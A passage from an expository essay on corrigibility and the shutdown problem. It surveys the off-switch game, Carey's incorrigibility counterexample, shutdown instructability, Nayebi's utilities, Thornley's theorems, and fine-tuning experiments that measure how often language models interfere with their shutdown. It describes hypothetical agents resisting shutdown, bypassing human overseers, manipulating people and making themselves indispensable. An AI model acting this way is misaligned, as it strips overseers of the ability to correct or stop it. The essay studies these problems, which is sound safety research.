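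The failures may not all be due to poorly chosen formulas. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* considers two conditions that resemble parts of the original list. *Weak indifference*, which corresponds to desiderata 2 and 3, requires the agent to prefer one action to another if it is better both when an event happens and when it does not, however either action affects the event's probability. *Sane pure bets*, which corresponds to desideratum 5, requires the agent to prefer the action with the higher expected utility if both actions leave the event equally probable.

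The proof uses an imaginary war between Northland and Southland. The agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier tends to talk his hosts into surrendering, and he charges a small fee for carrying a bet against them.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | Payoff if Northland wins | Payoff if Southland wins | Probability that Northland wins | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
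| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Under sane pure bets, the agent must prefer the second row to the first and the fourth to the third. Under weak indifference, it must prefer the third to the second, because the third yields 0.1 more whoever wins, and the first to the fourth for the same reason. These preferences form a cycle, so no agent with consistent preferences can satisfy both conditions. An agent with the 2015 compensating term satisfies weak indifference and therefore violates sane pure bets. It would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if the button is not pressed and destroys a million if it is, even if a press is nearly certain.

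A commenter on the proof questioned whether a corrigible agent should satisfy sane pure bets. For example, an agent tasked with raising human intelligence could run careful trials with people's cooperation, or release a virus that makes everyone cleverer and also makes them never want to switch the agent off. Both plans leave the probability that anyone presses the shutdown button near zero, and the virus works sooner, so an agent that satisfies sane pure bets would prefer the virus.

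## The off-switch game and later definitions of corrigibility

Utility indifference compensates an agent for a shutdown so that it has no reason to care whether one happens. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a design in which the agent would want people to keep control of the switch. Their robot tries to give a human what she wants but is unsure what that is. If she reaches for the switch, the robot learns something about her preferences that gives it a reason to stop.

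### An uncertain robot and a rational human

The game lasts one round. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. She knows U but cannot write her preferences down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over U. The robot moves first and has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the human, which is worth U;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- propose the action and wait. The human then lets it go ahead, for U, or switches the robot off, for 0.

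Suppose the robot believes the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 9 − 1 = 8 on average. If the robot waits and the human always chooses correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 9 on average. The robot therefore waits, even though it is 90% sure she will allow the action.

Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this. A rational human lets the action go ahead exactly when U is not negative, so waiting is worth the expected value of max(U, 0). This is at least as much as the robot would get by acting or by switching itself off, and strictly more if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Decision theorists have long known that free information never lowers the expected value of a choice, and here the human's reply is the free information.

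The argument requires the use of the switch to depend on U. If lightning were as likely to disable the robot before a good action as before a bad one, the robot would learn nothing from a strike and gain nothing by risking one. A robot that is certain of its utility function also learns nothing from the human, so it waits only if she never makes mistakes.

Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but led to worse choices, and the loss grew with the number of actions available.

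### Humans who make mistakes

Suppose the human errs with probability p, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.1 × 10 × p = 9 − 10p, which exceeds 8 only if p is below 0.1. This threshold equals the robot's own probability of being wrong. Whenever the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot defers only to someone who is less likely to err than it is. If more evidence makes it 99% sure that the action is good, it will bypass anyone who errs more than 1% of the time. Arbital discusses this difficulty as the "problem of fully updated deference".

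Hadfield-Menell and colleagues anticipated this. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they showed that the incentive to wait is

σ² × (average rate at which the chance of approval rises with U) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

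Uncertainty and a discerning human increase the incentive, while confidence and frequent overruling reduce it.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. It showed that the robot's choice depends on five numbers: the probability that U is positive, U's average size when positive and when negative, and the human's reliability in each case. The formula in the main theorem has a slip that makes waiting for a perfect human worth 8 in the example instead of 9, but the formula in the proof is correct.

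The two kinds of error have different effects. If the human's only mistake is to approve bad actions with probability p, waiting is worth 9 − p, which never falls below 8. If her only mistake is to stop good actions with probability p, waiting is worth 9 − 9p, and the robot bypasses her once p exceeds one ninth. In this example, she loses control of the robot because of false alarms. That is awkward for a safety device, because a careful supervisor who is unsure will tend to press the switch too often.

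In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a robot that receives a series of orders and infers the human's preferences from them. They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. In their simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were right. It eventually gained more from disobeying when the human was more error-prone. They regard this as an argument for giving robots some autonomy. In their example, a self-driving car should give way when its owner takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but not when a child switches on manual driving by accident.

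A more recent version, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), has the human send the robot information about her preferences, from which the robot estimates U. If she is only boundedly rational, the robot must be uncertain about its estimate or it will disable the switch. The 9 − 10p calculation shows that this uncertainty is not sufficient.

### Robots with the wrong model

In all these cases the robot's beliefs are sound. If the programmers had mistakenly told the robot in the example that the action could not be bad, it would value acting at 10 and waiting at 10 × (1 − p), so even the slightest chance of human error would make it bypass the switch. People most want an off switch for situations like this, where the designers have made a mistake.

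Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built a counterexample around such a mistake. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework of robots that learn what a human wants while helping her.) The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot takes the value of the risky action to be 2 + 52θ. That formula makes the risky action worth 2 or 54, both more than 1, so the faulty robot takes it whatever the human says and whatever it believes about θ. In 5% of cases the sign is wrong and θ is 1, and the human loses 50, which lowers her expected utility by 2.5. She gains at most 2 in the remaining cases, so she would be better off without the robot. An off switch does not help, because the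 faulty robot has no reason to obey it.

Carey then tried several patches:

- If engineers hard-wire the robot to obey a shutdown order, the human can get 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot that can find a way around the state in which the button works will take it.
- A large reward for shutting down stops the faulty robot, but it also makes the sound one shut down.
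- A simple form of utility indifference works if avoiding the button costs the robot a trifle. It fails if the robot gains a trifle, for instance by reusing the button's parts.

The theorems of Hadfield-Menell and Milli assume that the robot draws correct conclusions about the human's preferences from what it observes, so they do not cover Carey's robot. Carey calls the theorems "no substitute for a working shutdown button" and argues for guarantees that rest on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified piece of code.

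Milli and colleagues had also studied wrong models and found another way for the robot to fail. Suppose three actions are worth −v, 0 and v, where v depends on the human's preferences. Whatever v is, the middle action is never the single best. If the human orders it anyway, perhaps because she cares about something missing from the robot's model, the robot will not comply, since no preferences in the model explain the order. Robots whose models left out relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and those whose models included irrelevant ones obeyed more. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few. They also propose that the robot begin by following orders and check how well its model predicts them. Carey replies that a system protected against some kinds of modelling error will still resist correction when its model has other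 kinds.

### Private information and other ways of learning

A human and a robot may know different things even if the human is rational and the robot's beliefs are sound. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give each player separate observations of a state that each may know only in part. An invented case shows why the robot might then bypass a human who makes no mistakes. An assistant wants to restart a server. Only the assistant can see whether there is a backup, and only the human knows whether a customer is online. Restarting is worth −10 if there is no backup and a customer is online, and +5 otherwise. The four combinations are equally likely.

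If the assistant always asks, the human refuses whenever a customer is online because, given what she knows, the restart is then worth (5 − 10)/2 = −2.5. The average result is 2.5. If the assistant instead restarts the server without asking when it sees a backup, and asks only when there is none, the human can infer from the question that there is no backup, and the average rises to 3.75. An assistant that wants what she wants will choose the second policy. It could also tell her about the backup, if it had the means, but giving the human more information does not reliably make the assistant more deferential. Garber and colleagues showed that it can make the assistant less deferential, because waiting itself conveys information.

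In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), Sven Neth questions the inference that an AI agent uncertain about human preferences will defer to humans. He argues that an agent might not value learning, and that even one that does might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. The first point concerns the principle that free information never hurts, which applies to agents that maximise expected utility and trust themselves to revise their beliefs correctly, but a real system may do neither.

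Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that their game is also limited because the human's reply is the only source of information about U. If the robot could disable the switch, study her in some other way and then decide, a good enough study would be worth 9. Waiting would be worth 9 − 10p, so the robot would prefer the study if she made any mistakes at all.

Each of these cases violates a condition of Theorem 1, so none refutes the theorem, but they are global counterexamples to the informal claim that uncertainty about human preferences makes an agent corrigible. Most of the responses resemble lemma-incorporation, since they identify the condition that fails and state it openly. An exception is the reply that the agents' disobedience is a feature. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) attributes this view to Milli and colleagues, and the opposing view, that it is a bug, to Carey.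 Calling disobedience a feature is monster-adjustment if the original aim was an agent that accepts correction. If the aim was an agent that serves people well, it is a fair defence, and the example of the toddler in the car supports it, but it does not justify the behaviour of Carey's robot, which overrules a human who is right.

### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt started from the behaviour they wanted and left open what might motivate it. In their model the agent acts, the human decides whether to request a shutdown, the agent acts again, and it then shuts down or carries on. Zero stands for a neutral level of human utility. Their running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. Shutdown instructability, the property that their results about indifference concern, consists of three conditions:

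- **Obedience.** If the human requests a shutdown, the agent and any subagents shut down with certainty. In causal notation, P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1, so the condition covers requests that she would never make in the ordinary course of events. It excludes a chatbot that closes one window and opens another.
- **Vigilance.** The human requests a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she can expect more utility from it than from letting the agent continue. The agent must ensure that this is so. An obedient chatbot could otherwise lie about its plans so that the request never came.
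- **Caution.** The expected utility of shutting the agent down is at least zero. Without this condition an agent could make itself indispensable. Suppose it takes over a power grid so that letting it run is worth −50 and stopping it is worth −100. A vigilant human would not ask it to stop, and an obedient agent would continue to do harm.

The proof that such an agent benefits the human divides the situations she might face into two groups. In the first, shutting down is better than continuing. Being vigilant, she requests a shutdown, and the obedient agent complies, so she gets exactly the utility of a shutdown. In the second, continuing is at least as good as shutting down, so she gets at least the utility of a shutdown whatever she requests. Her expected utility across both groups is therefore at least as high as if the agent always shut down, and caution guarantees that the expected utility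 of always shutting down is at least zero.

The new definition still permits a good deal of manipulation. The agent may influence the human's mood, her preferences, or her instructions about anything other than shutdown, as long as it also does enough good. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. An agent could even manipulate the human into being vigilant. The 2015 list of requirements for corrigibility prohibited attempts to manipulate. Carey and Everitt replaced this with conditions on behaviour and its results, partly because a tester can check behaviour without knowing what an agent intends. They state what the new definition leaves out, so the change is closer to exception-barring than to monster-barring.

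Carey and Everitt also show why obedience matters even when an agent can work out what the human wants. A chatbot could manipulate people into saying the opposite of what they mean and then do the opposite of what they say. It would shut down exactly when they wanted it to. But if a user came to care simply about the chatbot doing as she says, it would fail her every time. They prove that an agent leaves people better off than a shutdown would, across all changes of mind that preserve vigilance, if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

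The definition is hard to apply because vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises some reward subject to the three conditions, and prove that it yields a shutdown-instructable agent whenever one exists. This result is close to Definition P, since the algorithm is restricted to agents that already have the property. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a designer who could supply the true utility function could simply build an agent that maximised it. The proof of benefit avoids the algorithm's circularity. Vigilance compares the expected utility of the agent's actual behaviour with that of a shutdown, but none of the three conditions requires that behaviour to be beneficial overall, so this has to be proved.

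### Nayebi's five utilities

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, returned to utility functions. His assistant plays a version of Garber's game in which it can also send messages to the human. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, with weights chosen so that safety outranks the task. The weights in the table are an invented example.

| Utility | What it measures | Range | Weight |
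|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Deference | +1 for waiting for the human's reply, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | −1 or +1 | 10 |
| 2. Switch access | Penalty for changing the probability that the switch works | −1 to 0 | 8 |
| 3. Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | −1 or +1 | 6 |
| 4. Low impact | Penalty for changing a set of other quantities, adapted from attainable utility preservation | −1 to 0 | 5 |
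| 5. Task | Ordinary usefulness | −B to B | 1 |

Write w₁ to w₅ for the weights, which must decrease down the list, and c for the size of the smallest impact penalty above zero. Nayebi requires:

- w₁ > w₃ + ½w₄ + Bw₅
- w₃ > ½w₄ + Bw₅
- w₄ > 2Bw₅/c

The example satisfies these conditions with B = 1 and c = 0.5. An assistant that waits scores at least 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2, even if it lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails at its task. Without waiting, it scores at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3, so an optimal assistant always waits. By Theorem 1 of Nayebi's paper, it also preserves the switch, tells the truth, incurs no impact penalty and otherwise pursues its task, which covers four of the five desiderata. The fifth, about subagents, does not arise in a single step.

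The first part of this theorem comes close to Definition P. In it, deference means waiting, the assistant is rewarded for waiting, and the conclusion is that the assistant waits. Because waiting never damages the switch in this game, the proof does not use the second utility, and its weight does not appear in the three conditions. But Definition P makes a counterexample impossible, while here one can check whether a given set of weights makes safety outrank the task, and a badly chosen set would fail this check.

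Nayebi's assistant is immune to the counterexamples about fallible humans and private information because learning is no longer its reason for waiting. In the earlier example, waiting for a human who tosses a coin is worth 9 − 5 = 4, while acting is worth 8. The robot in the original game would act, but Nayebi's would wait and lose 4 units of expected value. It would also let the toddler switch it off. Someone who wants reliable human control may gladly accept that loss. But the original game gave a helpful agent a reason to defer, whereas here the designer has to build deference in directly.

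The proof of the claim about impact depends on an unstated assumption that some truthful message always reduces the penalty to zero. Suppose a user wants the assistant to delete an old file, which is worth 1 to her and incurs an impact penalty of 0.5. If she approves whatever the assistant says, an assistant that waits cannot avoid the penalty. The weights satisfy every stated condition, so the example contradicts the conclusion in the same way as Lakatos's cylinder. The situation is worse if messages can influence the user, because approval gives the assistant a total of 10 + 6 − 2.5 + 1 = 14.5, while a refusal that changes nothing gives it 16. The assistant therefore has an incentive to pick whichever true statements will make her refuse. A refusal is a shutdown in this game, so this is the incentive the third desideratum was supposed to exclude.

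### Learned utilities and longer interactions

Theorem 2 allows for errors. It bounds the probability of acting without approval, lying or incurring an impact penalty by C × (ε₁ + 4ε₂), where ε₁ is how far the assistant's policy falls short of the best one, ε₂ is the largest error in its learned utility function, and C depends on the margins by which the weights satisfy their conditions. For the weights in the table, C is 3.2. To keep the probability of failure below 1% with perfect planning, the learned function must be accurate to within about 0.0008, on a scale from −30 to 17.

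This result adds content because an engineer can use it to work out how much accuracy a guarantee requires. The requirement is severe because the theorem needs a limit on the error in every possible situation, while Nayebi's abstract describes utilities learned to a certain mean-squared error, which is an average. A learned function can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong in a rare case. If the sign of the deference term were reversed, as in Carey's example, the error would be 20 and the bound would be far above 1, which makes it uninformative.

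Theorem 3 covers interactions of T rounds. If the reward for waiting stops at shutdown, an assistant that cares about future rounds has a reason to stay on, and might lie in one round to collect more of it in later rounds. The theorem prevents this by requiring the safety margins to exceed anything the assistant could gain later, which limits the discount factor γ. Nayebi gives a limit of one third in the most favourable case, but his conditions require γ to be below one ninth, because the margin for impact is smaller than w₄ and must exceed a future term larger than 8w₄γ/(1 − γ). He suggests clipping the rewards to allow higher values of γ. If the same clipping applies in every round, it cannot raise the limit above one half, because the gain from correcting one mistake can't exceed the full range of the clipped reward.

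One step in the proof also fails as written. It subtracts the whole possible future loss from the gain, even though the gain occurs only with probability P. If P is 0.01, the margin is 2 and the future term is 1, the printed estimate is 0.02 − 1 = −0.98, but the next step requires 0.01 × (2 − 1) = 0.01. The future loss should also be multiplied by P, because the corrected policy differs from the original only when the mistake would have occurred. This is a local counterexample in Lakatos's sense, since it refutes a step in the proof but not the conclusion.

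The conclusion is weak over many rounds. The bound on failure contains the sum 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term for each round. With γ = 0.1 and ten rounds, the sum multiplies the error by about 1.1 billion. A separate result limits a "control meter", which runs from 0 to 1 and represents how much control people have lost. For ten rounds, the bound on the probability that the meter ever passes 0.5 is 98.8%, even if the assistant never fails. The guarantee of benefit to the human requires the average task utility in every safe situation to be at least B. B is the maximum, so the assistant must always perform perfectly, and the permitted error is then zero.

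The multi-step setting also introduces subagents. Nayebi meets the fourth desideratum by stipulating that any agent the assistant creates inherits its five utilities. His proofs of benefit, which rely on Carey and Everitt's theorem, also assume vigilance and caution, so the five utilities contribute only obedience. He shows why such assumptions are necessary with the example of an assistant that waits, tells the truth and then carries out a harmful action because a careless human always approves.

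### Checking an arbitrary agent

An attacker might overwrite the five utilities, so Nayebi asks whether anyone could check the modified agent. He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, one can build an agent that runs the program and violates corrigibility only if the program finishes. An algorithm that could check every agent could therefore determine whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The result does not rule out proofs about particular designs, and a designer can choose an agent that is easier to check.

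Nayebi then restricts the check to a fixed number of steps. He claims that a randomised algorithm can efficiently decide whether an agent has *zero* probability of a violation within that limit, and do so without revealing the agent's code or its users' data. The algorithm in the proof runs the agent repeatedly and passes it if the estimated failure rate is below a quarter. An agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten will usually pass, although its probability of a violation is not zero.

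The problem goes beyond a badly chosen threshold. Suppose an agent assigns random truth values to the variables in a logical formula and misbehaves only if they make the formula true. The agent is safe exactly when no assignment makes the formula true. An efficient algorithm of the kind Nayebi claims would therefore solve the satisfiability problem in randomised polynomial time, which nobody knows how to do. Repeated runs can support the weaker claim that an agent does not misbehave often within the limit. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million runs without a failure.

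### Objections and a narrower claim

In February 2026 Nayebi published a revised workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, which answers several objections. One is that an assistant could mislead people with true statements. Nayebi replies that the impact penalty blocks statements that lead to irreversible outcomes. The penalty does this only if the outcome affects one of the quantities the designer chose to track, and in the case of the old file, the same penalty gives the assistant a reason to mislead. Another objection is that the assistant might accumulate options or propose a flawed sensor. Nayebi answers that the penalties compare the result with what would have happened if the assistant had done nothing, and that the assistant cannot shift this baseline because the environment fixes it.

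He also changed the baseline. In the first version, "doing nothing" left the world exactly as it was, so the assistant was penalized for changes that would have happened anyway. The new baseline lets the world change as it would without the assistant. Two suggested additions to the tracked quantities record whether the assistant's values are unchanged and whether anything in its surroundings could press the switch. The second does not remove the incentive in the file example, because it measures whether someone or something could press the switch, not whether the assistant has persuaded someone to press it.

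Nayebi's design is also in tension with an impossibility result at the start of both versions. The result is that no agent maximising a single reward can satisfy all five desiderata in every environment of a certain kind, which includes an action that replaces the agent's reward with a large constant. Nayebi argues that his design escapes this result because the safety terms outrank the task. But the assistant still maximises a single number, the weighted sum, so it would also have an incentive to replace that number with a larger one. His theorems avoid the problem by assuming that the assistant cannot alter its utilities, an assumption Holtman had criticised in the 2015 model.

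The most visible change is to the main claim. In 2025 Nayebi called his work the "first implementable framework for corrigibility" and suggested ways to estimate each utility in current language models. In the 2026 version he calls it the "first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game" and warns that it is not a ready-made solution for current models. This is not monster-barring, because Nayebi narrowed the scope openly. "Complete" is still too strong, since the design meets the subagent desideratum by stipulation and the self-shutdown desideratum only if a suitable message is always available.

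## Thornley's shutdown theorem and the dispute over its assumptions

Utility indifference and the off-switch game were attempts to design an agent that people can safely switch off, and critics responded by describing agents that fit the design but still caused trouble. The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes the opposite kind of claim, that useful agents will often interfere with their off switches. A counterexample to his claim would be a useful agent that leaves its off switch alone, so here the critic is the one arguing that the danger is smaller than it looks.

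### Six assumptions

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, keeps the desiderata of Soares and colleagues except the one about subagents. The agent must shut down when the button is pressed, must neither prevent nor cause a press, and must otherwise do its job. The theorems of Soares and colleagues covered agents that maximise expected utility, while Thornley's apply to a wider class.

His agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Its choice affects the probability of a press and nothing else. He makes six assumptions about its preferences, which range over "lotteries", meaning sets of possible futures with a probability attached to each:

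1. **Option set independence.** Whether the agent prefers one lottery to another does not depend on what else is available.
2. **Backward induction.** The agent looks at least one step ahead, predicts what it would do after each action, and judges the action accordingly.
3. **Indifference to attempted button manipulation.** The agent does not care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.
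4. **Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries.** If the agent is indifferent between two outcomes, moving probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
5. **Transitivity.** If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
6. **Better chances.** It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher probability of getting X instead of Y.

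Under the theorem, an agent that prefers carrying on to shutting down will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause a press. By assumptions 3 and 4, the agent values a shutdown after tampering just as much as one without it, and likewise for carrying on. The three actions therefore differ only in how likely they make a press. By assumption 6, the agent picks the one most likely to lead to the outcome it prefers.

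The theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference between the two outcomes. Thornley's second theorem shows that such a lack of preference will be rare if the agent's preferences are *complete*, which means that it either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. Even a slight improvement to one option turns exact indifference into a preference. Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer among lives of the same length. It can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairings of a short life with a long one.

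A third theorem shows that patient agents will make sacrifices to influence the button. If an agent would give up 50 facts now to discover 101 at the next step, it will also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101.

The obvious remedy is to break assumption 3 by training the agent to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts that this would be reliable. One reason, which Soares and colleagues also gave against penalties, is that the agent may learn to avoid only the methods of tampering that its trainers thought of. Another is that the aversion might be too weak to outweigh an incentive to tamper that is stronger than any in training.

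Thornley uses the theorems as a list of assumptions to examine, much as Lakatos's teacher uses Cauchy's proof. Any agent that is sure to leave the shutdown button alone must violate at least one assumption, so he asks of each whether a useful agent could violate it and whether that would help. In 2024 he found none for which both answers were clearly yes. He has since concentrated on completeness.

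### Preferences between lives of the same length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley says an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

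This pattern is coherent. Someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none when chocolate chips are added to the mint, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. A large enough improvement would give a person a preference, but no improvement would make a POST agent prefer a longer life to a shorter one.

One objection is that such an agent might choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley answers that a competent agent in the real world is never certain when it will shut down, so every option leaves some probability of each length. He derives a different condition for these choices, called neutrality, under which the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between lengths. The derivation needs a further assumption, that an agent with no preference among several outcomes will not give anything up to make one of them more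 likely. For example, a customer who is happy to let a wheel choose an ice-cream flavour has no reason to bribe the seller to fix the spin.

His main example is an agent that cares only about paperclips and can spend effort on resisting shutdown.

| Option | Paperclips if it shuts down early | Paperclips if it shuts down late | Probability of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
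| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options at each trajectory length separately, finds that allowing shutdown is better at both, and allows it. If one option is better at one length and worse at another, then under an extension of the result, the agent adds up the expected utilities at each length, ignoring how probable the lengths are. It can therefore still invest. Given a choice between $1 now and $3 at the next step, with a small risk of shutdown in between, it compares 1 + 1 for taking the $1 with 0 + 3 for waiting, and waits.

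The proof that a neutral agent never resists shutdown assumes that some way of allowing shutdown is better than resisting at one length and no worse at any other. Thornley makes this assumption an explicit condition of the theorem, which is lemma-incorporation, and then looks for cases that violate it. An agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because the site is convenient. Or it might regard surviving an attempt at resistance as evidence of its own power. If that evidence raised the 2 in the table to 10, resisting would be better than allowing shutdown, at 10 against 4. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even better evidence, so the agent would make only feeble attempts, which would rarely succeed.

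He also concedes that neutral agents "manage the news", as the agents of Soares and colleagues did. Suppose an agent has $2 and a coin is about to land. On heads, it will earn nothing more and shut down late. On tails, it could earn another $3, but there is an 80% chance that someone will shut it down first. It can build a robot beforehand that cuts this risk to 20%. The agent ends up with $2 if it is shut down early, with or without the robot. But the robot raises the average amount it ends up with if it shuts down late from $2.50 to $3.33, because a larger share of those cases now include the extra $3, so the agent builds it.

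Thornley thinks this will seldom matter, because the agent has to bind itself in advance, which uses up resources. But those resources have to be worth a fair amount to deter the agent. If it gives both lengths equal weight, it will build any robot that costs less than about 42 cents.

### Training results

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves from square to square collecting coins. Each run ends after a fixed number of steps unless the agent enters a square that delays the end. The agent plays a series of runs on the same board, and the reward for a coin of value c is

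λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the number of the current run, a is the number of earlier runs of the length the agent has now chosen, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most it can collect at the chosen length, and λ is a constant, here 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent made its first four runs long. Another long run would multiply its reward by 0.9² = 0.81, and a short one would multiply it by 0.9⁻², or about 1.23. The agent would benefit from alternating, but it cannot remember earlier runs, so its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as much as it can.

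Two measures show how well the agent learns this. *Neutrality* is the entropy of its choice of length, −Σ p(l) log₂ p(l), where p(l) is the probability of length l. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. *Usefulness* is the average fraction of coins the agent collects out of those it could have collected in a run of the length it chose. Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy that maximises the new reward also maximises both measures.

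Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, moved on to neural networks, using two standard training algorithms, PPO and A2C. They trained the agents on 976 boards and tested them on 200 others. In a later version of the paper, they also fine-tuned two small language models on written choices, such as whether to finish a policy memo on schedule or request more time. The table compares agents trained with the new reward to agents trained with an ordinary one, and the fine-tuned language models to the same models before fine-tuning.

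| Agent | Neutrality, comparison | Neutrality, new reward | Usefulness, comparison | Usefulness, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, one board | 0.199 | 0.995 | 0.936 | 0.900 |
| PPO, unseen boards | 0.000 | 0.747 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| A2C, unseen boards | 0.000 | 0.769 | 0.635 | 0.742 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.009 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.709 | 0.999 | 0.944 | 1.000 |

On unseen boards, the new reward improved Usefulness as well, possibly because random choices kept the agents from memorising their training boards. But a high Neutrality score shows only that an agent randomises between lengths, as it was trained to. The safety argument also requires that such an agent will not give anything up to change its lifespan.

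Cullen and colleagues tested that step on the language models with 500 new prompts. In one prompt, a model drafts a speech for a mayor. There is a 60% chance of an early shutdown, in which case the draft would score 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, in which case it would score 9. The model can spend effort to change these odds to 30% and 70%, but the scores then fall to 3 and 8. Interfering raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, but a neutral model should still decline. Before fine-tuning, Qwen interfered with an average probability of 0.62 and Llama with one of 0.42. Afterwards the figures were 0.30 and 0.23.

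That change is in the direction the theory predicts, and it appeared in a kind of choice that was not part of training. But the theory predicts a probability of zero. Control prompts also suggest that Llama learned something cruder than neutrality, because it became less likely to influence its shutdown even when doing so improved the score at every length.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, asks what such theorems contribute to the argument that AI could destroy humanity. Sceptics often say that people could switch a dangerous system off, and defenders of the argument reply that shutdown is hard. Thorstad points out that this reply works only if shutdown is hard when a catastrophe is at stake. He therefore defines a "catastrophic shutdown problem", in which the agent must shut down on request when its actions would lead to existential catastrophe,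 must not try to prevent such requests, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. He drops the requirement that the agent never cause a shutdown, since he sees nothing wrong with an agent encouraging one when it is about to do terrible harm.

Thornley's model includes a button that someone may press, but no request to shut down. Thorstad adds a stage at which a human can ask the agent to shut down. He compares the agent to his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting it has found but drops it when told to. A request can change an agent's beliefs, because it is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous. It can also make other preferences relevant, because an agent that cares about human wishes will not be indifferent between obeying a request and defying it.

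Neither possibility refutes the theorem. If the request convinces the agent that shutting down is better, the theorem still applies and implies that the agent will try to *cause* a press. This is a success in Thorstad's version of the problem but a failure in Thornley's. If the agent minds defying the request, it violates assumption 3, so the theorem does not apply to it, just as the improved version of Euler's theorem does not apply to the picture frame. Thorstad's cases instead cast doubt on the informal claim that useful agents will normally satisfy the assumptions.

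Both cases also require the agent to care about people to some extent. An agent that cares only about making paperclips has no reason to expect fewer of them when it learns that its owners are alarmed. Thorstad accepts that an agent might be this indifferent, but he says that anyone who relies on this has to argue for it. In his view, the fact that agents won't always do what people want does not show that they would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe. He remarks that his dog is disobedient too, but "he will not eat me". Thornley's doubts about a trained aversion to tampering apply equally to a trained respect for requests. The two disagree about how much regard for human wishes training will produce, and neither the theorem nor the comparison with the dog settles this.

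Thorstad makes a similar objection to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, who assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. In an unfamiliar situation with many ways to carry on and one way to shut down, most of those functions favour carrying on. Thorstad replies that training does not make all these functions equally likely. For example, an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never seen one before.

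### Whether the narrower problem is a fair one

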